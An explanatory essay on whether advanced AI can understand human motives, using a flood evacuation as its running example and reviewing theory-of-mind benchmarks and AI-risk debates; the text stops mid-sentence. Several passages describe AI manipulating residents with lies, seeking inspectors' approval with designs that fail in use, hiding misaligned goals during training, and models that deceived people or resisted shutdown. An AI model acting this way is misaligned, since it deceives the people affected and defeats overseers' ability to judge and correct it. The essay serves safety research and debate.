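# Whether an advanced AI can understand human motives well enough to act wisely

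## What it means to understand a person's motives

Understanding a person's motives means knowing which wants, fears, loyalties and beliefs about the facts lead that person to act. People understand one another in this way all day, mostly without effort. Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) can do it became a practical question once AI systems began to plan and carry out work that affects many people at once. Such a system may excel at science, engineering and logistics but still misjudge why people act as they do, and that mistake alone can make a technically sound plan fail.

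### A flood evacuation

Suppose a river town puts an AI in charge of its flood evacuation. The AI forecasts the water, assigns the buses and times the warnings it sends to every phone. The forecast is right, the roads are clear, and by evening most of the town has left, except for a few households on the low streets. They look the same on the AI's map, but they have stayed for different reasons. A retired couple think the warning is exaggerated, because the last two came to nothing. A shopkeeper believes the warning but expects looters. A woman also believes it but won't leave her father, who can't get out of bed and whom no one has offered to move.

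Refusals like these are common. In early December 2026, residents of Stone Island, Florida, stayed in their homes as the St. Johns River flooded, although the county offered shelters, temporary housing and supplies, according to WFTV's *Stone Island residents refuse to leave as St. Johns River flooding continues* (2026). In the survey behind Chapman University's *Fleeing Death* (2018), 43% of Americans gave protecting the home from looters as a reason not to evacuate, 34% gave pets and 32% the cost. Fear of looting does seem to affect behaviour. A research bibliography at the Natural Hazards Center records that the more a person fears looting, the less likely they are to respond to a warning. *Evacuation guidance*, from Britain's National Fire Chiefs Council, also mentions people who are unwilling to leave another person, an animal or a possession.

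Each motive calls for a different response. The couple resemble the residents in the interview study *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*, who remembered false warnings and had never seen a large flood. One had expected to be safe on the roof. Sending such people the same message in capital letters repeats a warning they have learned to discount. Better evidence might persuade them. Scientific American reports that a review of 127 evacuation studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency emphasised images of the danger and the sight of neighbours leaving.

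None of that helps the shopkeeper, who is already convinced about the water. The Cabinet Office's *Evacuation and shelter guidance* (2014), written for British emergency planners, advises that persuading people their property will be safe could be essential to getting them to leave. It suggests visible policing. The woman needs a vehicle that can carry her father, but first someone has to find out about him. The Cabinet Office warns that some frail people won't be on any list, and proposes knocking on doors.

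### Belief, desire, motive, preference and value

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. The name is a little misleading, since the ability does not require an explicit theory.

A *belief* is what a person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. The couple's belief about the flood is false, but it explains what they did better than the river's actual height does. A *desire* is what a person wants to be the case. All the households want to survive, so this desire cannot explain why some left and others stayed.

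A *motive* is the desire, fear, loyalty or other reason that moves a person to act. The person may not state it or even know it. The shopkeeper might tell the bus driver that the water will never reach his door, because that is less embarrassing than admitting he would risk his life for his stock. An AI that took him at his word would treat him like the retired couple and send him pictures of the river.

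A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. The shopkeeper would rather stay than leave his shop unguarded, but he would rather leave if the shop is guarded. A patrol on his street would therefore reverse his choice without changing his motive. Someone's past choices are a poor guide to what they will choose when the options are new, unless one also knows the reasons for those choices.

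A *value* is something a person considers important across many situations, including when judging their own desires. The woman may badly want to run and be ashamed of wanting to. People are also often irrational and act against their values, which Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* counts among the obstacles to teaching values to machines. If the woman panicked and fled, an observer who inferred her values from her conduct would conclude that she cared little for her father.

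### Predicting, explaining and responding

The phrase "understanding people" tends to cover three abilities: predicting what people will do, explaining why they do it, and responding well. An AI can have one of these without the others.

The town's AI might learn from records of past floods that households with certain incomes, ages and addresses tend to stay. It could then flag all three homes correctly and put the right number of rescue boats on standby without knowing why anyone was staying. Such predictions can even leave out the facts that matter most when a rescuer is trying to persuade someone to leave. *Pet Ownership and Evacuation Prior to Hurricane Irene* found that owning a pet was not a statistically significant risk factor for staying, so a forecaster could drop pets from the model with little loss of accuracy. Yet 51% of the pet owners who stayed reported that pet-related problems,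 such as transport or having no place for the animal, had influenced them to a great degree. They gave these reasons after the event and may not have described them all accurately, but a rescuer who ignored the pet would probably fail to persuade such an owner to leave.

An AI may also be able to explain a person's decisions without being able to predict them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Perceptions to Decisions*, a study of wildfire evacuations, that two people who perceive the same risk may decide differently because one faces a traffic jam or has no shelter within reach. The AI could know everything about the woman's loyalty to her father and still not know whether a neighbour with a van will come by at six.

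Language models have shown a more surprising version of this gap, in which they can tell what a person knows but are much worse at predicting what the person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models with 1,147 very short stories, which language models helped write and people checked. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Strong models nearly always answered the question about her knowledge correctly. Even GPT-5 did far worse at predicting what she would do next, and the best result on that question was 84.1%, from OpenAI's o1-preview.

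Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It recognised the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A coin toss would score 50%, so the model tended to choose the wrong answer, expecting Mary to act on a fact that only the reader knew. The equivalent mistake in the flood would be to expect the retired couple to leave because the water is in fact coming. When Saxena and colleagues added a reminder of the character's mental state, accuracy on behaviour rose to 63.2%, so much of the failure lay in not using information that the model could already produce. These models are older or smaller than the best now in use. The results show that a model can recognise a state of mind and still fail to predict behaviour from it, but they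 are weak evidence of how large this gap is in current systems.

Suppose the AI predicts that the shopkeeper will stay and knows exactly why. It messages him, falsely, that police are guarding his street. He leaves, which may save his life, but he will not believe the warning at the next flood. The Cabinet Office says responders must be confident that people's homes are secure before telling them so. The AI might instead try to force him to leave, but NFCC's *Evacuation and shelter* says that in Britain even the police generally lack that power over responsible adults and can only recommend leaving.

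Refusing to evacuate is sometimes a deliberate choice rather than an error to correct. The Weather Network's *Why don't people evacuate disasters?* describes research on Indonesian villagers who farm the slopes of the volcano Mount Merapi, partly because the soil is good and partly because their presence in the danger zone puts pressure on the government to attend to their needs. A clearer warning does not address either reason. Responding well takes judgement about risk, honesty and other people's rights, as well as an understanding of the villagers' reasons.

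A town with enough money could also respond decently without explaining anything. It could send patrols, ambulances and photographs of the river to every street, which would work for the motives someone had anticipated.

Knowing what people want is also different from caring about it. A looter could work out the shopkeeper's fear as accurately as the police do, but would use the knowledge differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the point more generally, in an argument discussed by Quanta Magazine: more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal.

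### How a language model learns about people

A language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots and agents, learns first from text that people wrote. During training, the model is given a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next word would have received a slightly higher probability, and repeats this across an enormous number of books, articles, websites and conversations. Nobody labels the motives in this text, but a model that has learned something about loyalty will better predict the words of a story in which a daughter refuses to board the bus, so training favors learning it.

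Training on text teaches a model a great deal about how people write about motives, but the text has gaps. Writers leave out what every reader knows, and they often explain themselves after the event. People who seldom write appear almost only in other people's descriptions.

Later training works on the model's own output. In one form, people compare two attempts and pick the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind they pick. Quanta Magazine describes a simple robotics example in which people watched short clips of a robot attempting a backflip and chose the one that looked best. Raters can see whether a backflip looks right, but when a model explains why the shopkeeper is staying, they can tell whether the explanation sounds perceptive and usually can't find out whether it is true of him.

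In another form of training, a program checks the result, such as whether code runs, a proof holds or a number is correct. The town's AI could practise river forecasting in much the same way, because by morning the gauge shows whether the forecast was right. No comparable instrument shows why the woman stayed. This is one reason to expect an AI's engineering to improve faster than its grasp of motives, though skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to understanding motives.

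In a small experiment, Saxena and colleagues gave a model a few steps of extra training before each test question, either on related questions with their answers or only on predicting the words of the related stories. On a test of nested beliefs (what one character thinks another character thinks), training on answers beat training on stories by 13.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.7 for GPT-oss-20B, and training on stories alone brought no improvement. The advantage shrank to about two points on SimpleToM and nearly disappeared on a test of tracking beliefs over time. A few training steps are a poor substitute for months of reading, so the result suggests at most that, for some kinds of social reasoning, feedback on answers taught these models something that more stories did not.

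An AI's *human model* is whatever it uses to predict and interpret people, whether its designers wrote it down or it formed in training.

### Distribution shift

A system learns its model of people from situations that have already happened. *Distribution shift* occurs when the situations it meets come to differ from those it learned from. The circumstances may be new, as when a river rises two metres above any recorded level. Or they may look familiar while people's reactions have changed, as when people stop evacuating at the sound of a siren after two false alarms.

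Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that pools the votes of many decision trees, on survey answers from Colorado's 2021 Marshall Fire and used it to predict who had evacuated in California's 2019 Kincade Fire. It was right about 80% of the people, but it predicted that everybody would leave, so it missed every person who stayed. When the researchers mixed surveys from several fires for training and testing, the same method had found 55% of those who stayed. Their own system, which combined the language model Claude 3.5 with a psychological theory of evacuation, was right about 76.5% of the people in the Kincade Fire. An emergency planner would still prefer it, because it found 87% of those who stayed.

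### The argument in four premises

These points combine into an argument about advanced AI:

1. An AI's capability in other fields can outrun its understanding of people.
2. Ordinary use may not reveal the gap.
3. Unexpected events expose it.
4. By then the AI's actions may be irreversible.

Suppose the town's AI has run the buses and drains for ten years without trouble, and the council has gradually given it control of the flood-relief gates too. On the night of the great flood, it opens a gate into the low-lying streets, which its forecast of human behaviour lists as empty.

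The premises concern what can or may happen, so they describe a possible route to disaster without estimating its probability. They also depend on one another. For example, if ordinary use revealed the gap, the council would learn of it from a minor mistake with a bus route and would keep control of the gates.

A Quanta Magazine column raises a serious objection to the first premise. It rejects the idea of a machine that surpasses people in all cognitive tasks yet lacks common sense and remains oddly mechanical. It argues that human intelligence is bound up with goals, values and a social environment, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports a pure intelligence apart from them. This counts against an AI that is superior at everything except understanding people, but the premise requires only one that is far ahead in hydrology and mediocre at understanding shopkeepers, and the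 objection is weaker there. Evidence from human minds also may not apply to machines that developed differently. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of published concerns about AI, includes the related danger that an AI will have to reason at a human level about important moral issues and lack the ability.

A US military research programme, ASIST, provides a useful precedent for the second premise. It built AI coaches with abilities resembling theory of mind to assist search and rescue teams. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that teams could complete the experimental tasks without much social interaction, so the coaches had little need for those abilities. Good results on such tasks therefore cannot show whether a coach understands people, and the same may be true of ten years of running buses.

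On the third, *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) notes that people rarely act rationally to maximise their own benefit, especially under the stress of a disaster, while existing disaster simulations assume idealised behaviour. Such an assumption can be harmless in a planning tool until a disaster happens. Even an unexpected event won't necessarily make it harmful, because people may happen to do what the faulty model predicts, or the AI may notice that its predictions are failing and ask for help.

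The fourth premise depends on how much the AI controls and how quickly it acts. An *irreversible failure* is one after which no one can restore the earlier options without unacceptable sacrifice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought whose adherents believe that switching on a superintelligent AI before solving the problem of its goals is irreversible in the strongest sense, because nobody could regain control of it or change those goals. They usually fear an AI that understands people extremely well. The argument here requires neither superintelligence nor hostile goals, only an AI that controls something like the relief gates and is wrong about who is still at home.

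## An AI with superhuman insight and a capable AI that misreads people

An AI that knows the households on low-lying streets better than their neighbours do could make a flood worse by exploiting that knowledge. A different AI could forecast the river perfectly and still make the flood worse by opening a relief gate because it wrongly believes those streets are empty. Precautions against manipulation may do nothing to prevent this kind of misreading, and one proposal for preventing manipulation would deliberately produce an AI that knows little about people.

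### Two kinds of AI and four cases

An *insightful AI* is an AI that understands people better than any human does. It would have to outdo an experienced negotiator in a negotiation and a close friend in guessing what someone is ashamed of. Understanding includes explanation, so a system that forecast elections better than any pollster but could not explain why people vote would not qualify. A system that stopped understanding people whenever something unusual happened would not qualify either.

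A *socially weak AI* is highly capable in other fields but models people poorly. A reasonable benchmark is a competent adult with the same information. If the bus driver can tell from a short conversation that the shopkeeper fears for his stock, and the AI can't tell from the transcript, the AI has done poorly. Its capability in other fields matters because nobody would give control of a river town's gates to a chatbot that misreads people and can do little else, so such a chatbot is no threat to the town.

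Many possible AIs fit neither definition, such as one about as perceptive as an ordinary person. The same AI might also read some people far better than others. It could be extremely perceptive about people who often post their opinions online, yet badly misread an old man who has never written anything there.

Whether an AI cares about people is a separate question. Here, an AI *cares* about people if it gives weight in its choices to how their lives go, and not only as a means to another goal. It need not feel anything to meet this definition. An AI that soothes the residents only because panicking crowds slow down the buses does not care about them, even if its messages sound kind.

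| | Cares about people | Does not care about people |
|---|---|---|
| **Insightful AI** | Overrules people for their own good, or pursues a slightly wrong idea of it | Manipulates people |
| **Socially weak AI** | Does well-meant harm | Treats people as objects and does damage it doesn't register |

If an AI understands people but doesn't care about them, the danger is that it will manipulate them. A system with a good psychological model can infer which mistakes its overseers are likely to make and how they would react to anything it does, according to *Thoughts on Human Models* by Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In the flood, such an AI might want the low streets empty for reasons of its own. Instead of arguing with the woman who won't leave her father, it could falsely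 tell her that an ambulance had already collected him from the back door.

An AI that cares about people but lacks insight into them can do harm while trying to help. Suppose it thinks the shopkeeper is refusing because he doesn't know about the water. It sends him one alarming forecast after another until he switches off his phone, and then he misses the message about the police patrol. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a comic version of the same mistake. Some humans announce that they have finally programmed an AI to optimise their preferences instead of its own. The AI declares that it will cover the universe in paperclips of humans' favourite colour, though it admits it isn't quite sure which colour that is. It never questions its assumption that humans want the paperclips.

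*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses whether a child might learn never to steal simply because stealing always led to punishment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, answers with a human precedent. He says the Soviets believed in a psychology like this, without innate instincts, and tried to build a new kind of person based on it. They failed, which he counts as an experimental test of the theory, though he calls his own answer facile. How much the planners cared about the citizens they were remaking is debatable, but good intentions would not have rescued a plan that depended on a false psychology.

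An AI with both insight and care could still be dangerous, because it may care about something slightly different from what people need and have the skill to get it. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, imagines a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty. It would repeat the same "best" day forever. The supplement calls this particular outcome implausible because engineers skilled enough to get so close could also have stopped the AI from acting before they finished. A less tidy example is an AI that wants to preserve humanity but edits people to suit its taste, much as a conservationist with the power might edit agonising parasites out of nature.

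Yudkowsky had earlier described a machine with no understanding of people and no concern for them. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* he imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified event occurs. A man in a wheelchair can't rescue his mother from a burning building, so he turns to the pump. It doesn't accept requests in English, so he sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. Each exception he adds expresses another of his judgements, and he can't list them all in advance. Yudkowsky concludes that the only safe genie is one that already shares all its user's judgements.

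### Knowing what people mean and caring about it

People seldom state everything they want. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) explains that a competent person usually knows enough of the context to guess what a request means, or knows to ask. Even so, a friend may bring a hot coffee to someone who wanted an iced one. An AI that understood people would presumably guess at least as well as the friend. That suggests people could make a superintelligence safe simply by telling it to be good to them and letting it work out the details.

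In 2013 Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued against this route in a reply to Richard Loosemore. Loosemore had argued that a machine that couldn't tell "maximise human pleasure" from "put everyone on a dopamine drip" would be confused about a great many other things, and so would never have become powerful. Bensinger described the comforting conclusion people draw from this, that if an AI doesn't understand the instruction to be friendly, it is too stupid to be dangerous, and if it does understand, getting it to obey should be simple.

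He replied that an AI may understand the instruction perfectly and have no inclination to follow it. A superintelligence would have an accurate picture of the world, including what its makers meant. Whether it acts on that knowledge depends on its goals. Similarly, people know that natural selection "designed" sex for reproduction, but they use contraception without guilt.

The obvious fix is to instruct the AI to adopt people's values once it is clever enough to understand them. Bensinger argues that programmers would have to put this instruction into an early system, which he calls a seed, that then improves itself into a superintelligence. The seed can't yet understand what "what people value" refers to, so the programmers must give it a criterion that a limited machine can apply. If that criterion is slightly off, the seed grows into something that pursues the slightly wrong thing with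 great skill. The programmers can't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because it doesn't exist yet.

Later defenders of this position argue that caring is much harder to produce than knowing because the two get different feedback. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry or economics will make predictions that fail, which puts pressure on it to correct those beliefs. Wrong preferences may not cause such failures. If an AI wants to calculate digits of pi but has worked out that its trainers want diamonds, it will make diamonds for as long as that serves its goal, so during training it looks exactly like an AI that wants diamonds.

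Critics answer that trainers decide what to punish. If half the training examples reward good conduct, bad conduct is penalized as much as false beliefs are. The AI can also learn finer distinctions as training continues. For example, after learning not to lie, it could learn the exceptions. This is a good reply for conduct that trainers can observe and judge, but it doesn't help much with the diamond-maker, because trainers find nothing to object to in its conduct.

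Bensinger grants that a sufficiently advanced superintelligence should be able to master both programming and human preferences. An AI short of superintelligence may not have mastered both. He says the seed AI must be an excellent programmer but need not be a good moral psychologist, which in effect makes it a socially weak AI. He discusses its blunders only briefly because he expects it to become much more capable.

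If an AI's understanding of people lags behind its other abilities, Loosemore's argument has a gap. He assumes that serious confusion about people would keep a machine from becoming powerful. But a town council might give an AI power by putting it in control of the flood gates, simply because the AI is superb at hydrology.

### Does capability bring understanding?

The more closely an AI's understanding of people follows its other abilities, the less likely a capable AI is to misread people for long. There are good reasons to expect a fairly close link.

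Nearly any ambitious goal involves people. They own the land, staff the power stations and can switch the AI off, so an AI that can predict what they will do has an advantage whatever its goal. Learning about people also relies on a general ability to reason from evidence, so a fault that stopped an AI from learning psychology would probably impair its understanding of economics too.

It would also be hard for an AI to avoid learning about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* notes that designing a city's transit system requires some idea of who will use it, and that even an abstract puzzle contains traces of the people who made it. Language models learn first from human writing, which contains far more information about people, so the image of a cold, calculating machine that knows everything except people doesn't fit them well.

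The case against a close link between general capability and insight into people rests mostly on feedback. *How intelligent should our models be?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, works best with clear rules and results that a computer can score, as in games and formal problems. A working day lacks these, because people pursue conflicting aims that play out over anything from seconds to decades, and they often make up their reasons afterwards. The post concludes that progress on formal problems is tangential to modelling humans. The contrast in feedback is real, but the conclusion goes too far if reasoning skill carries over from one field to another.

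Mathematics shows how far an AI can get under good conditions. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A computer can't check in this way why the woman on the low streets stayed at home.

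This result shows that an AI can reach the top of one field through a kind of practice that hardly exists in another. It isn't evidence either way about how well Claude understands people, and Claude may understand them very well.

Some human behaviour gives quick, clear feedback. A company can find out within hours which of two messages made more people click or buy, and an AI could practise on such results almost as it practises on proofs. But this training would reward whatever made people click, even if the company never learned why it worked. It might produce an AI that is very good at influencing people but no better at recognising what they need. This would be an unfortunate way for an AI that misreads people to gain insight, because it would learn to manipulate them well before it understood them well enough to be kind.

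These arguments make it likely that a very capable AI will know a great deal about people. But they give no reason to expect its knowledge of people to improve as fast as its engineering, or to be good enough by the time someone relies on it. A lag of a few years would hardly matter in a laboratory, but the town could hand over control of its gates before the AI's understanding of people caught up. Tests of social reasoning are needed to measure the lag in current systems.

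### What GPT-4 changed

After language models arrived, the debate over Bensinger's old argument became one about evidence. In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger reason to think that one part of the problem they described was easier than they had made it sound.

Barnett distinguished between understanding, specifying and caring. An AI understands human values if it contains the information about them. People have *specified* those values if they have something they can consult to learn how good or bad any outcome is. An AI's understanding alone doesn't give them this, because the AI might know the answer and lie or stay silent. Caring requires the AI to act on the values. Barnett's claim was only about specification. When asked whether an outcome was good, GPT-4 gave answers about as sound as an average person's, at least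 in text. It also generally did what users meant, even when that differed from what they literally wrote.

Barnett quoted a 2017 talk in which Soares called a scene from *Fantasia* a fairly realistic depiction of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail at anything so simple. In the discussion that followed, he agreed that developers could use a model of this kind to grade another AI's attempts at a task, and training would reinforce the attempts it graded well. He put the chance that this general strategy would work to his satisfaction above 50%, assuming researchers also solved other problems, such as how to make the trained AI adopt the judge's standards as its own.

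Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes mattered because someone has to get all of it into the AI's goals. He compared progress on prediction to progress on low-friction ball bearings for someone building a perpetual-motion machine. The bearings are useful, but a lack of them was never the obstacle. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that made the same point and pointed out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI. Barnett protested that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

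Soares came closer to addressing Barnett's actual point. He agreed that GPT-4 could say what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thought the hard part was finding a goal that stays worth pursuing when a superintelligence pursues it with all its power, and that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does not solve that problem. A human couldn't write such a goal down directly either. Soares suggested training a model only on text up to 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it comes up with the idea of pointing them at people's considered judgement instead of at a list of values. He expected the coming models to fail this test.

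Other participants disagreed about how useful a consultable judge would be. One objected that it also takes very little code to make an AI phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves anything. Another replied that a stranger lacks context and is slower than the machine, whereas a language model can be part of the system it advises and follow that system's reasoning. This seems right, since an adviser with full information is better than one without, but the advice still has no effect on a machine that has no motive to follow it.

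David Krueger worried that an AI whose values match people's closely enough for it to be safe as a chatbot might still be unsafe as a robot, because the physical world offers many more ways to exploit any remaining mismatch.

A more technical objection is that understanding people better may not make an AI more likely to end up with the right goal. Training tends to settle on a simple goal that fits the examples. An AI that understands people better can represent "do what people want" more simply, but it can also represent "do whatever gets people's approval" and many worse goals more simply. Better understanding therefore helps only if it makes the right goal easier to reach *relative to* the alternatives, and GPT-4's good answers don't show whether it does.

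Both sides gave some ground. Yudkowsky admitted that he and his colleagues had not expected GPT-4 and had not worded their older explanations to prevent misreadings after it arrived. Soares wrote that careful people could probably identify a worthwhile goal if they could do it indirectly, by pointing at human judgement. He also considered choosing what to optimise for less than a fifth of the problem, so even complete success there would not have changed his outlook much. Bensinger said he now saw better why Barnett thought the distinction important, but he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a consultable value function an important part of the problem. Barnett accepted from the start that MIRI had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and that GPT-4's answers did not show that it cared about them. A year later he stood by his conclusion but regretted wording it so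 carelessly that people predictably misread it.

Who said what before 2018 matters little now. Barnett was right that AI acquired a serviceable moral common sense early, in a system far short of superintelligence, and anyone who expected it to take longer should explain why it didn't. But, as his opponents correctly point out, this doesn't settle whether an AI would care about the morality it understands.

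None of them was defending the idea of a socially weak AI, and the evidence from GPT-4 counts against its crudest version, the broom that floods the room because it can't tell what "full" is for. But a milder version could still be true. The dilemmas that GPT-4 handled well stated the important facts, such as that Alice is in labour or that the tyre is flat. The shopkeeper doesn't say that he is afraid of looters, so an AI may know how to treat a frightened man and still not notice that he is frightened.

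### Human concepts and alien motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since discussed the link between knowing and caring in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote it shortly before starting a job at Anthropic and says that he speaks only for himself. He accepts that an AI can know what honesty is without having any motive to be honest. But current models begin their training on human text, so they learn concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early. He thinks this timing matters because later training can build on those concepts when it shapes the models' motives.

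Natural selection could not make people want to maximise their genetic fitness as such, since nobody had the concept until recently. Instead, it gave them hunger and lust, which people now satisfy in ways that do little to spread their genes. Carlsmith regards this limit as an important difference between evolution and AI training, and therefore as a weakness in the comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares often draw.

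Carlsmith also offers some evidence. Researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognise, though he warns that these are also the ones researchers are most likely to find and report. Fairly simple training has produced decent behaviour that carries over reasonably well to situations unlike those in training. When models have misbehaved, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons a person can follow, such as finishing the task. He complains that pessimists count the bad surprises as evidence and ignore the good ones. That's fair, although a model that behaves well because it wants approval would produce many of the same good surprises.

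Carlsmith still doesn't expect AIs to have human-like minds. He thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current models would be strange if anyone really understood them, and that they will lead to strange behaviour in realistic situations nobody has yet seen. But an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it doesn't see cats the way people do and is fooled by some doctored pictures that would never fool a person. Carlsmith hopes that an AI with odd motives might likewise be reliable in following instructions and refusing to seize power, provided nobody asks it to run the world according to its own idea of the good. He still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such refusals from machines cleverer than people.

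His view is only partly reassuring about a socially weak AI. Learning human concepts early makes an AI more likely to mean well, but it does less to ensure that the AI applies those concepts correctly when someone behaves in a way the training text never described. The AI may understand the concept of loyalty and still classify the woman on the low streets as stubborn rather than loyal.

### Building an AI that doesn't model people

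Most attempts to make AI safe involve teaching it more about people. A few researchers have suggested withholding that knowledge, since an AI that knows nothing about human psychology would have trouble manipulating anyone.

Kumar and Garrabrant give an argument about inspection that goes beyond manipulation. Suppose a highly capable AI designs a transit system for a new city. Its developers try it first on invented cities, and the designs look excellent. How far should they trust that impression? They want a high value for the probability that a design is good, given that it looks good:

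P(good | looks good)

If the AI knows about transit and nothing about its inspectors, a design that impresses them probably does so on its merits. If the AI also has a model of what inspectors approve of, it can find designs that score well with them but fail in use. Wherever those are easier to find than good designs, a design that impresses the inspectors is less likely to be good. *Thoughts on Human Models* compares this to an exam, where the marks of students who practise on past papers increasingly reflect how well they take exams rather than how well they know the subject.

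Leaving out the human model does not remove the problem entirely. Developers will reject designs that look wrong, adjust the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours systems whose faults they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider that pressure much weaker than the pressure from an AI that seeks approval as it works.

They also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. A bug could reverse the sign of an AI's objective, so that it minimises what it should maximise. If the objective was solving puzzles, the AI would avoid solving them. If it was a detailed account of what people value, the result could be about as bad as possible. An accurate record of human values would also give third parties something to threaten when they want to pressure the AI. Another concern is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

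Yudkowsky's version is the *behaviorist genie*. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, defines the behaviorist kind as one whose design keeps it from modeling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name comes from the psychologists in B. F. Skinner's tradition who avoided discussing inner mental life. Such an AI could still be brilliant with materials and machines, and might use them to achieve something very important. It would be less able to manipulate its programmers. It would also find it somewhat harder to redesign itself, because it would have limited insight into minds like its own.

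Enforcing the limit looks very difficult. The AI or its supervisors would have to notice every time it began to model a person, including when it modelled anything people had partly affected, which on Earth is most things. If human monitors had to approve each new subject, they might face a request every second. Arbital also considers an exception that would let the AI model its programmers, so that it could understand what they mean by their instructions. That model would have to be detailed enough to capture their intentions but too crude to help the AI manipulate them, and it isn't obvious that any model could be both.

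An AI that misreads people is also less useful. People want most things for human reasons, and an AI that can't model those reasons needs its tasks spelled out, which brings back the problem with the Outcome Pump. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that they don't know how to avoid this in complex domains. Even with a perfect theorem-prover or a perfect factory, people would still have to work out how to use it to make the future better. Kumar and Garrabrant present their arguments as a case for more research and say that other considerations may outweigh them.

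A reader's comment on the Arbital entry goes further and doubts that the idea deserves attention for now. The reader thinks nobody would give up so much ability for safety unless the world were remarkably well coordinated. The reader also argues that an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has a deep flaw, which will probably surface some other way. The point about incentives is hard to answer, but the second is weaker, since engineers often keep a hazard away from a system they don't fully trust without assuming that this fixes the system.

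Rohin Shah of DeepMind raised a different objection in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant. People can make an AI safer by supervising how it reasons as well as what it produces, but their comments on its reasoning also give it a lot of information about people. Shah guessed that such supervision might give an AI that does physics ten times as much information about people as it would otherwise receive, a number he said he had made up. He guessed that it would add only about 1% for an AI that does marketing, because that work is already about people. Keeping an AI ignorant of people therefore partly conflicts with supervising it closely. Garrabrant doubted that supervisors would ever be able to distinguish an AI that models people honestly from one that is manipulating them, but he thought they might learn to tell whether an AI was thinking about people at all. Shah had more faith in supervision,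 but he agreed that it is better to push AI towards physics and engineering than towards sales.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI raised in an artificial virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video, but developers of the leading general-purpose systems have since relied on human text. A behaviourist AI is still conceivable for a narrow job, such as river forecasting or turbine design.

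An AI without a human model would be socially weak by design, with the advantage that everyone would know about the weakness. The council could let it predict the water level and leave judgments about households to people. Kumar and Garrabrant recommend deciding early whether an AI should model people, and then doing it either very well or not at all. The town's AI falls between those options. Its rough human model lists the low streets as empty, and the council has connected that list to the gates. If the designers had left the human model out, they would have had to leave the decision to open the gates to someone who could find out who was at home.

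## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people want

An AI that makes decisions about people needs a model of them, and the most plentiful evidence for building one is what people do, such as which brand they buy, which road they take to work, and which invitations they turn down. But people often act against their own wishes, and an AI that assumes their choices match their wishes can conclude the opposite of the truth.

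### Inverse reinforcement learning

A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers write the reward function and the AI searches for behaviour that scores well. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the AI watches someone behave and searches for the reward function that best explains what they did. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000.

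The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that learns how to cross a city from an expert's routes. If the robot merely copies the expert's turns, it can fail at an intersection the expert never visited. If it works out what matters to the expert, such as distance or traffic, it can plan new routes. A typical algorithm estimates how much the expert cares about each feature, computes the best route under that estimate, compares it with the expert's actual route and adjusts the estimate. According to the textbook, the problem has no unique answer, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a driver who always takes the river road may like the view or dislike traffic lights.

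Real people are also inconsistent, and sometimes take the slower road for no particular reason. Researchers usually allow for this by assuming that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(beta times its utility):

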